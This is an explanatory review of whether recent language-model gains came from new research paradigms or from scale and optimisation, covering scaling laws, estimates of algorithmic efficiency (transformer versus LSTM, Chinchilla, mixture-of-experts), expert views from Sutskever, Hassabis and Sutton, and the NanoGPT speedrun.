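# Do major AI gains come from new research paradigms or from scale and optimisation?

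## The question, the terms and the main positions

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. They have dominated artificial intelligence (AI) research since about 2020, and successive generations have scored higher on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. From one generation to the next, companies usually trained with more computing power and data while researchers also changed the methods. Forecasters disagree about how much of the improvement came from each.

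The answer affects what progress to expect from AI. If scale drives progress, forecasters can extrapolate from spending on chips and data centres, which outsiders can track. If progress depends on discoveries, they have to guess how often discoveries will come, who will make them and how much each will improve AI. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that could do the full range of mental work that people do.

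### How developers make and use a language model

Developers begin with pretraining. They gather text, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining produces what is called a base model.

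Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and doubling the parameters or the tokens doubles the total.

A base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. Part of post-training teaches the model to imitate good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the simplest version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. The model receives a problem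 and may produce hundreds of thousands of steps before offering a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that single score is the training signal for every step.

Long attempts use a lot of compute and the model learns little from each one, so RL can use very large amounts of compute. Sutskever had gathered from posts on Twitter that companies were by then using more compute for RL than for pretraining. This is hearsay, though he is well placed in the industry. Developers used to pretrain on all the text they could get, but for RL they must choose which tasks to build. Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the public tests, and that this helps explain why models score so well on tests but perform less well in ordinary use.

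Using the model also takes compute. Each token it produces requires about two operations per parameter, so our 70-billion-parameter model needs some 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, it needs about 100 times as much compute. Improving performance this way is called inference scaling. Reasoning models rely on it, because developers train them with RL to write out a long chain of steps before answering.

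Companies also use compute for experiments that never reach a product. Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend five to six billion dollars a year on these experiments. Sutskever replied that large companies divide their research compute among many projects, and that much of the money they raise goes to serving users. Anyone who credits an advance to "more compute" has to specify whether that means the final training run, the experiments before it or the computation used for each answer.

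### Scaling laws

For pretraining, the relation between compute and loss is regular enough to write as an equation, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

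An invented example has a floor of 1.7, a constant of 1 and an exponent of 0.1, with compute measured in multiples of a starting budget. At the starting budget, the loss is 2.70. Ten times the compute brings it to 2.49, a hundred times to 2.33 and a thousand times to 2.20. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor, so a thousandfold increase removes about half. The loss falls predictably, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

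Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early laws of this kind in 2020. They advised developers with a growing budget to put most of it into larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team corrected this advice with its Chinchilla model, whose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens are the figures in the example above. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had been trained on far less text with about the same compute. Developers drew a rule from this, which Patel (2023) gives in *Will scaling work?* as dividing additional compute about equally between more parameters and more data. By then the laws were reliable enough to use in planning. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models, some of which used a ten-thousandth of the compute.

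However, the equation predicts loss, while people buy models for the work they can do. Whether better prediction leads to better work has to be established empirically. The equation also describes only one method at a time. When Patel interviewed Sutskever two years later, he knew of no comparably clean relationship for RL.

### Scaling, optimisation and new paradigms

Scaling means moving along the existing curve by applying the same method with more compute, more data or a larger model. Optimisation means getting more out of an existing method through tuning, engineering or better data, without changing how it works. It usually shifts the curve, so that loss is somewhat lower at every budget. A new paradigm is a method that changes how additional compute or data turns into capability, or that creates a new place to use them. It can make the curve steeper, or it can add a second curve, as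 inference scaling did.

Researchers express the value of a better method as its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. The research group Epoch AI points out that this factor need not be constant. If a method makes the curve steeper, its gain grows as training compute grows, and the method is called scale-dependent. Suppose that somebody finds a method with an exponent of 0.15 in place of 0.1, and that everything else in the example stays the same:

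| Compute (multiples of the starting budget) | Loss, old method | Loss, steeper method | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1× |
| 10 | 2.49 | 2.41 | 3.2× |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 10× |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.05 | 32× |

At the starting budget, the new method appears to offer no advantage. After a few years of rising budgets, it improves efficiency by a factor of 32. An analyst who measured efficiency each year would record steady "algorithmic progress" and might attribute it to a series of new ideas, when the cause was one old idea and much more hardware. This interaction between methods and scale causes much of the difficulty in attributing past gains.

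Some advances are easy to classify. Filtering poor text out of the training data is optimisation, because it lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute without changing how the model learns. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a new paradigm. It replaced an older design, the LSTM, and in the experiments that Epoch AI reviews, its loss falls more steeply than the LSTM's as compute grows.

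Chinchilla is harder to classify. The DeepMind team changed the ratio of model size to training data, which every developer already had to choose, without inventing a new kind of network or training objective. A change counts as optimisation if the method still works in the same way, and here it does, so Chinchilla belongs under optimisation, with a note that its gain depends on scale. But Epoch AI lists the change beside the transformer as one of two innovations whose gains grew with scale, and someone who classifies changes by their effect on the scaling curve would call it a new paradigm. Because the gain was large, this choice moves a sizeable share of measured progress from one heading to the other.

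The people in the debate don't keep to these definitions either, so some of their disagreement is about words. Sutskever hesitates to call the recent growth of RL "scaling", and prefers to ask whether a company is using its compute productively. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind counts a good deal of innovation as part of scaling up.

### General methods and compute

The classic argument for the power of scale is Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that the same pattern has recurred throughout seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and at first it helps. Then computation gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes them. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay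 of researchers who had spent years encoding chess knowledge. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

Sutton's claim is about the long run, and every one of his examples includes a change of method, though people often cite his essay for the view that bigger models are all anyone needs. In those examples, researchers had to replace hand-written rules with search, or hand-designed image features with trained networks. Researchers can use the lesson to judge which new methods will last, but it gives them no reason to stop looking for new ones. A 2026 essay at Econlib objected that human insight still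 matters, since people now use it to shape and steer large learning systems. A reader replied that calling for better general learning algorithms does not refute the lesson, and the reader is right, going by the text of Sutton's essay.

Sutton himself expects language models to lose to systems that learn from experience, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. He expects them to reach the limits of that text. Patel asked why a developer could not start with a language model and add the experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that nothing rules this out, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge always get locked into it and lose, though he admitted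 to speculating about why. Four or five historical cases are weak evidence for "always". Patel also raised the gold-medal result of a language model with RL at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, where a machine can compute the consequences of a move, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned, so on his view even spectacular results in mathematics do not refute his objection.

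Patel's 2023 essay is a better source than Sutton for the more familiar claim that present methods plus scale will be enough. The essay is a debate between two invented characters, the Believer and the Skeptic. The Believer points out that performance had improved consistently across eight orders of magnitude of compute and sees no reason for the trend to stop at mediocre reasoning. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP and a hundred thousand times more text than exists, so models would have to generate their own training material. The Skeptic observes that nobody had yet shown reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities.

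Patel then put the odds at 70% that scaling, algorithmic progress and hardware advances together would produce AGI by 2040, and at 30% that the Skeptic was right. The 70% covers methods as well as scale, so it isn't a forecast for scale alone. He also thought language models were in deep trouble if self-play and synthetic data failed. The 2023 case for scaling therefore already depended on techniques that no one had publicly shown to work at scale.

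### The case for new ideas now

Sutskever divides the recent past into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025. He explains the second period partly by economics. Pretraining gave companies a recipe with predictable returns, and managers find it much easier to spend more on a known recipe than to tell researchers to go and discover something. Everyone therefore did the same thing, until there were, in his phrase, "more companies than ideas". But the supply of text is finite, and compute is already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform everything, though he thinks it would make a difference.

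His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice. A second student practises for only 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. Similarly, a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, but people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and evolution could not have prepared them for those. Sutskever infers that people learn by some better principle that researchers have yet to find.

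The inference is reasonable but hard to test, because Sutskever says circumstances prevent him from discussing his ideas about the principle. He also has an interest in the claim. His company had raised three billion dollars, far less than its largest rivals, and its prospects depend on ideas mattering more than having the biggest computers. There is some historical support for that narrower point, since no single experiment in the development of the transformer used more than 64 GPUs, and those were 2017 models. Patel replied that the field adopted the transformer only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

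Some readers took the interview as a prediction that progress would stall. The Decoder (2025) reported his correction that scaling will keep producing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. Rising test scores are therefore compatible with his view. Evidence against it would have to show models closing the gap in how much they can learn from a few examples.

Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the views of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. A new kind of neural network that made language models obsolete would therefore support LeCun's view but do little to support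 Marcus's.

### New methods that scaling then fills

Hassabis led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became chief scientist at its parent company, Alphabet (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). He told the presenter Hannah Fry that the laboratory put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he was betting AGI would need both (transcript in Versolexis, *The future of intelligence*).

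Hassabis was more specific in January 2026, when Alex Kantrowitz asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* why worries about a slowdown had faded. He said that developers had found plenty of room for improvement with existing architectures and data. He still thought that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, and he named the likely areas as continual learning (a model that goes on learning after its release), better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. He disagreed outright with LeCun, arguing that large foundation models (general models of the kind that pretraining produces) would be either a key component of AGI or the only one. He allowed that the result might be a hybrid like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which joined neural networks to a search procedure, and this puts him nearer to Marcus than the public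 quarrel would suggest.

The half-and-half split reflects a view that a new method, such as pretraining or RL on reasoning, allows some years of gains from adding compute. When the returns shrink, the field needs another method. Sutskever describes the move from pretraining to RL in much the same way, as a transition from one type of scaling to another. He and Hassabis disagree about how much the current methods can still deliver. In January Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. By May, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he was saying four years or even sooner, citing growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. DeepMind's published thinking still includes both scaling and new methods. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside better coordination among AI agents and AI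 that improves itself.

### What researchers thought in 2025

The most widely quoted evidence on expert opinion is a survey of 475 people published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence.

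The 76% figure is weaker evidence than people have taken it to be. Respondents in AAAI (2025) chose which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, and the 76% may likewise describe a self-selected subset of the 475 respondents. The wording was also ambiguous. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the question as being about scaling large language models, but a respondent could read "current AI approaches" as including or excluding RL on reasoning. Hassabis, who expects one or two more breakthroughs, could honestly have answered "unlikely".

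The survey has also become dated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the report, told Live Science that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and the article listed the absence of GPT-5 among the signs of trouble. OpenAI released GPT-5 five months later. Russell's deeper objection, which does not depend on release dates, is that current networks represent many concepts so inefficiently that they need vast amounts of data and still end up with gaps. He points to ordinary players who can beat "superhuman" Go programs by finding those gaps.

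### Observations that would separate the positions

Sutskever and Hassabis both expect today's models to keep improving with scale, and everyone in the debate expects large computers to matter, so neither outcome would show which position is right. The table lists observations on which the positions differ. Its first column of predictions follows Patel's Believer, except in the last row, where Sutton's forecast is the one that differs from the others.

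| What to observe | General methods and compute win | New ideas are needed now | New methods open channels that scaling fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a hundredfold more compute on existing methods | Broad gains continue, including on unfamiliar tasks | Test scores rise, but models still need far more examples than people do | Gains continue in recent channels and shrink in older ones |
| Pace of progress over several years | Follows the growth of compute, with no break when a new method arrives | Practical ability lags behind test scores until someone finds a better learning principle | Speeds up after a new method, then slows as its channel fills |
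| Where the next major advance starts | In the organisations with the most compute | Possibly in a smaller laboratory that is trying something different | In a modest experiment, whose value shows once a large laboratory scales it up |
| What the next major method looks like | Learns from its own experience and displaces models trained on human text (Sutton) | Generalises from few examples, as people do (Sutskever) | Adds continual learning, memory or planning to foundation models (Hassabis) |

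## Measuring how much training efficiency came from new methods

A compute-efficiency gain is easy to calculate when someone has trained models of several sizes with both the old and the new method. If the old method needs 6 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^23, the gain is 3×. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, and is always relative to some older method. A developer who uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount the old method would need for the same result.

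Effective compute measures scale and methods in one unit. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better pretraining methods between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. Because the two factors multiply, analysts use logarithms to divide the credit. A million is 6 factors of ten and 22,000 is 4.3, so physical compute accounts for 58% of the growth and methods for 42%.

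Forecasters project effective compute by multiplying growth in training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth of about 4× a year in training compute with better algorithms, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows 10× a year. If spending on chips slowed, a forecaster using this method would lower the growth rate for training compute but not the one for algorithmic efficiency. Whether that is right depends on where the efficiency gains came from.

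### Two ways of estimating the yearly gain

Few researchers retrain the past decade's designs at today's scale, so most estimates come from records of existing models. For each model, the analyst needs the training compute, a capability score and a release date. The datasets are small because companies often keep the compute secret and benchmarks tend to become uninformative within a year or two.

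Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, calls the simpler method "lines on a graph" in a newsletter for Epoch AI. The analyst fixes a capability level, finds the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measures how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement falls by a factor of about 60.

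Only a handful of models determine each trend line, so two releases close together can produce an absurdly steep slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a saving of about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. The choice of capability level also affects the result, as Epoch AI's *revisiting algorithmic progress* explains in discussing an older study that found a 44-fold saving for image classifiers. New methods seem to matter little if early models could have reached the chosen level with somewhat more compute, but they get nearly all the credit if those models might never have reached it with any amount of compute.

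The other approach, which Ho calls "fancy statistics", is to fit one equation linking capability, compute and time to all the models at once. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data, and let each parameter and token become more effective every year at a constant exponential rate. They fitted this equation to 231 models tested on standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

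Such equations lean heavily on one quantity, the benefit of compute when methods stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many benchmarks into one capability score and uses this equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k). The values of k come from three of Meta's Llama families, each with four models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. On average k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6×, each year. The estimate is 4× using k from Llama 2 alone and 20× using k from Llama 3.1 alone.

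| Source | What it measured | Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | Fitted model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (recalculated later) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | Fitted model | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Combined benchmark score, 2023–2025 | Lines on a graph | 20× (overall judgement) | 2× to 200× |

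The error bars on the estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The central estimates are much closer together, and they differ partly because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while the others evaluate finished models and so capture some of the benefit of post-training. However, companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to count it properly.

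### When better methods change the budget

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill (2025) pointed out a problem that more data would not fix. The 2024 equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year, but some are ahead, and each chooses its budget after seeing how well its own methods work.

Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also gather the most data. Their models have low loss for both reasons, but the equation has no term for their better methods, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress in methods. If laboratories with good methods instead collect less data, because they can beat their rivals with a modest dataset, the equation overestimates progress in methods.

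Some evidence points to the second case. Controlled experiments give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives one near 0.04. Estimated progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate for this would cut it from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass because the experiments and the historical data differ in many ways. In his simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which way budgets and methods were correlated.

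Ho concedes that the criticism could be devastating. His best guess is that training efficiency improves 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He gives some weight to different approaches all being consistent with fast progress, and some to individual comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b far outscores GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after about the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

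He also finds his own estimate of 10× a year odd. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between two designs that look fairly similar. Better data may explain part of the difference, and the rest may come from a few older methods that became more valuable as budgets grew.

### Rebuilding the 22,000× from its parts

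In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much each method contributed to the 22,000× gain in training efficiency, which they date from 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component and keep the rest of the model the same, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

Most components made little difference, but a few had larger effects. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to the start of each layer made training 1.87× more efficient. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67× gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. The gains overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design, predicts a 21.7× improvement, but the complete modern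 transformer was only 7.9× more efficient than the LSTM. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each one contributes.

They used estimates from other studies for the methods they could not test: 2× for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only part of the network for each token; about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens; and 3× for better data. Even with these included, the total is about 76×, or roughly 1/290 of 22,000×.

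The team then tested whether scale could explain the gap. They trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling curve to each kind. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. A "retro" transformer, without four later improvements, had an exponent of 0.089. The change from LSTM to transformer therefore made the curve steeper, while the later improvements hardly affected its slope.

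They calculated the gain from Chinchilla instead of training models to measure it. They assumed the Chinchilla law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's earlier advice. By their formula, the efficiency loss is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and about 7× at 10^23, so the mistake wasted little compute when researchers made it and much more as models grew. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain at 2× to 4× for the largest models of their time.

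Extending all these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following totals:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted, including MoE | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a total gain of 6,930×, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. Their later revision cut the total to 3,360× but barely changed the share. The revised total implies progress of 2.1× a year and is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000×. Better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements or an error in the slopes could explain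 that gap.

Scale also helps explain why published estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain disagree. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 20× to 50× from the translation results in the original transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 77× at 2017 compute budgets and several hundred times at 2023 budgets. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×), but they assumed that the transformer lowers loss by a fixed percentage. Their equation gives almost the same gain at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^25, so it could not have shown a gain that grew strongly with scale.

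### How much rests on one exponent

Two points from the first version of the experiments are enough to see how the extrapolation works. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. Compute rose by a factor of 30 between them and the advantage by a factor of 4.1. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, the exponent is

ln(4.1) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

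From 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP is another eight factors of ten. The predicted advantage is therefore 6.3 × 10^(8 × 0.42), or roughly 14,000×. Epoch AI reads more than 20,000× off the same curves. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an exponent of 0.44 would produce it:

| Exponent | Predicted advantage at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2,300× |
| 0.37 | 5,700× |
| 0.42 | 14,000× |
| 0.47 | 36,000× |
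| 0.52 | 91,000× |

If the second measurement had been 20× instead of 26×, the exponent would have been 0.34 and the prediction about 3,300×, so a modest error in one small experiment can change the prediction fourfold.

The revised fits have the same problem. When both models reach the same loss, the transformer's advantage grows with its compute to the power (0.093 ÷ 0.067) − 1, or 0.39. Starting again from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP, the advantage reaches about 8,000× at 10^23. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, it would reach 2,700×, and if the exponent were 0.064, about 27,000×. The statistical error on that exponent is only 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of data and the assumed floor on the loss.

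They ran a similar check themselves, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. Their total, originally 3,360×, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain at either end of that range, so the evidence that a few methods dominate is stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

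### Objections to the extrapolation

The LSTM runs in the first version stopped below 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions concern budgets at least five orders of magnitude larger. The slope may not stay constant over that range. Kaplan's advice shows the risk of such extrapolation, since later researchers traced his error partly to the small size of his models.

Tuning may also favour the transformer, because researchers spent years learning how to scale it and published little on how to scale LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM scaled worse than the one-layer version they used. They accept that more thorough tuning could still narrow the gap.

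Theorists disagree about whether a change of architecture can alter these exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general mechanisms set the exponents for current language models and that design details change only the constants. This fits the near-identical slopes of the retro and modern transformers. LSTMs could still have a different slope under this account, because one of the mechanisms is averaging across transformer layers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changing the exponent within the transformer family, mainly by enlarging the model during training. One such model with 7.4 billion parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with about a twentieth of the compute, and the reduction in compute grew with scale. If this result holds at frontier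 budgets, the slope has changed again since the transformer was introduced.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models may improve training efficiency by far more than a constant 2×. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that the advantage over dense models, which use the whole network for every token, widens with model size and training budget. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, predicted and then confirmed a gain of over 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the total from 3,360× to about 12,000×. It would also strengthen the main claim, because MoE would move into the scale-dependent group and raise that group's share from 88% to 97%.

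The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the first version of the experiments matched the historical estimate almost exactly, even though it left out the methods that let models handle long documents, which should have contributed something. The lower revised total leaves room for their contribution.

### Methods that pay off only in large models

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion by separating methods that depend on scale, which they call compute-dependent, from compute-independent ones. Using published results, they classed the transformer, sparse attention (which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones) and MoE as compute-dependent, with gains between about 5× and 50×. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, each gave a gain of about 1.7×.

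Their own experiments, on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, support this only in part. Sparse attention cut efficiency to 0.52 times the baseline in the smaller model and 0.96 times in the larger, so the penalty shrank but no benefit appeared. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5× in the smaller model to 1.8× in the larger, which suggests that it does depend on scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

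*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI by a member of the Chicago group, compares two released models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls. Meta's took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the H100 itself. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better, so the apparent gain in training efficiency is about 11×. Josephson credits MoE, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and says that the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at scale.

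The 11× figure reflects more than MoE. Sanderson and colleagues note that the two models also differ in their chips and other methods, and their estimate cannot correct for differences in training data. Unlike FLOP, chip hours fall when a company keeps its chips busier or uses lower-precision arithmetic. To measure MoE alone, the group prefers a controlled comparison in an earlier Google model, which gave about 7×. The example is also a poor guide to yearly rates, because the two releases were five months apart and 11× in five months would come to about 300× a year.

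### What this means for the dispute

Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough division of credit between scale and new methods. They estimate that all the methods they count raise training efficiency by about 20× at a compute budget of 10^16 FLOP, and by 3,360× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer who moves from an LSTM at the smaller budget to a modern transformer at the larger one uses 1.3 million times more compute, and the new methods would have given a 20× gain even at the smaller budget. The remaining factor of 168 comes from combining the new methods with the larger budget, and neither change would have produced it alone.

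On a logarithmic scale, compute alone accounts for 63% of the growth in effective compute, new methods alone for 13%, and the combination of the two for 23%. The same data can therefore attribute about 87% of the growth to scale if the combined share is credited to scale, or 37% to methods if it is credited to the transformer and Chinchilla. Across the range of 485× to 35,860×, the combined share runs from about 16% to 30%, so it is large in either case. A few new methods mattered greatly, but most of their value appeared only when developers scaled them up.

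The measured yearly rate of efficiency improvement also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to dense transformers, because MoE's efficiency advantage over them stays at 2×.

Forecasters most need to know how much efficiency would have improved without the growth in budgets. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates this from an earlier version of the curves. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP it would have improved 155×, doubling about every 13 months,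 with nearly all of the gain coming from the switch to the transformer. A forecaster who expects spending on compute to stall should therefore lower both factors in effective compute, the amount of compute and the efficiency of training.

Forethought also sees a counterargument, which is that methods that look useless today may become useful with larger budgets. Past rates would then be a poor guide to future ones. It also expects reinforcement learning on reasoning to depend on scale, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

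Researchers also disagree about how much compute it takes to find such methods. Josephson thinks that laboratories with large computers have the advantage, because the best methods can look unpromising in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. The LSTM comparison partly supports Davidson, because its final experiments took three days on eight old V100 chips and still showed the difference in slope. But that team already knew which design had won, and still could not estimate its advantage at frontier budgets to within a factor of ten. A small laboratory might well find the next such method, but it would need a much larger computer to prove the method's full value.

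## Measuring what small optimisations and better data contributed

Gundlach and colleagues attributed only 12% of the gain in training efficiency to everything except the transformer and Chinchilla. But they counted only a few components and took their figure for better data from other studies. Companies make many more small changes and publish few of them. The NanoGPT speedrun is a fuller record of such changes, because anyone can read the code behind every improvement.

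### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The starting point was a 45-minute run by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The chips and the target stay fixed, so contestants can only win by improving the method or the code.

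In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March. Together, these records cut the speedrun time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI programming tool to help grade each record by the depth of its idea. Upgrading the software library PyTorch counts as shallow, and changing the batch size on a schedule counts as moderate. A deep idea is novel or comes from an unexpected field, and a breakthrough is original research that others widely adopt. METR also noted whether contestants had imported the idea, adapted it or invented it in the speedrun.

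Speedups multiply, so each share of the total is calculated using logarithms, as with effective compute. Shallow and moderate changes together made training 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times, so their share is ln(21) ÷ ln(31), or 89%.

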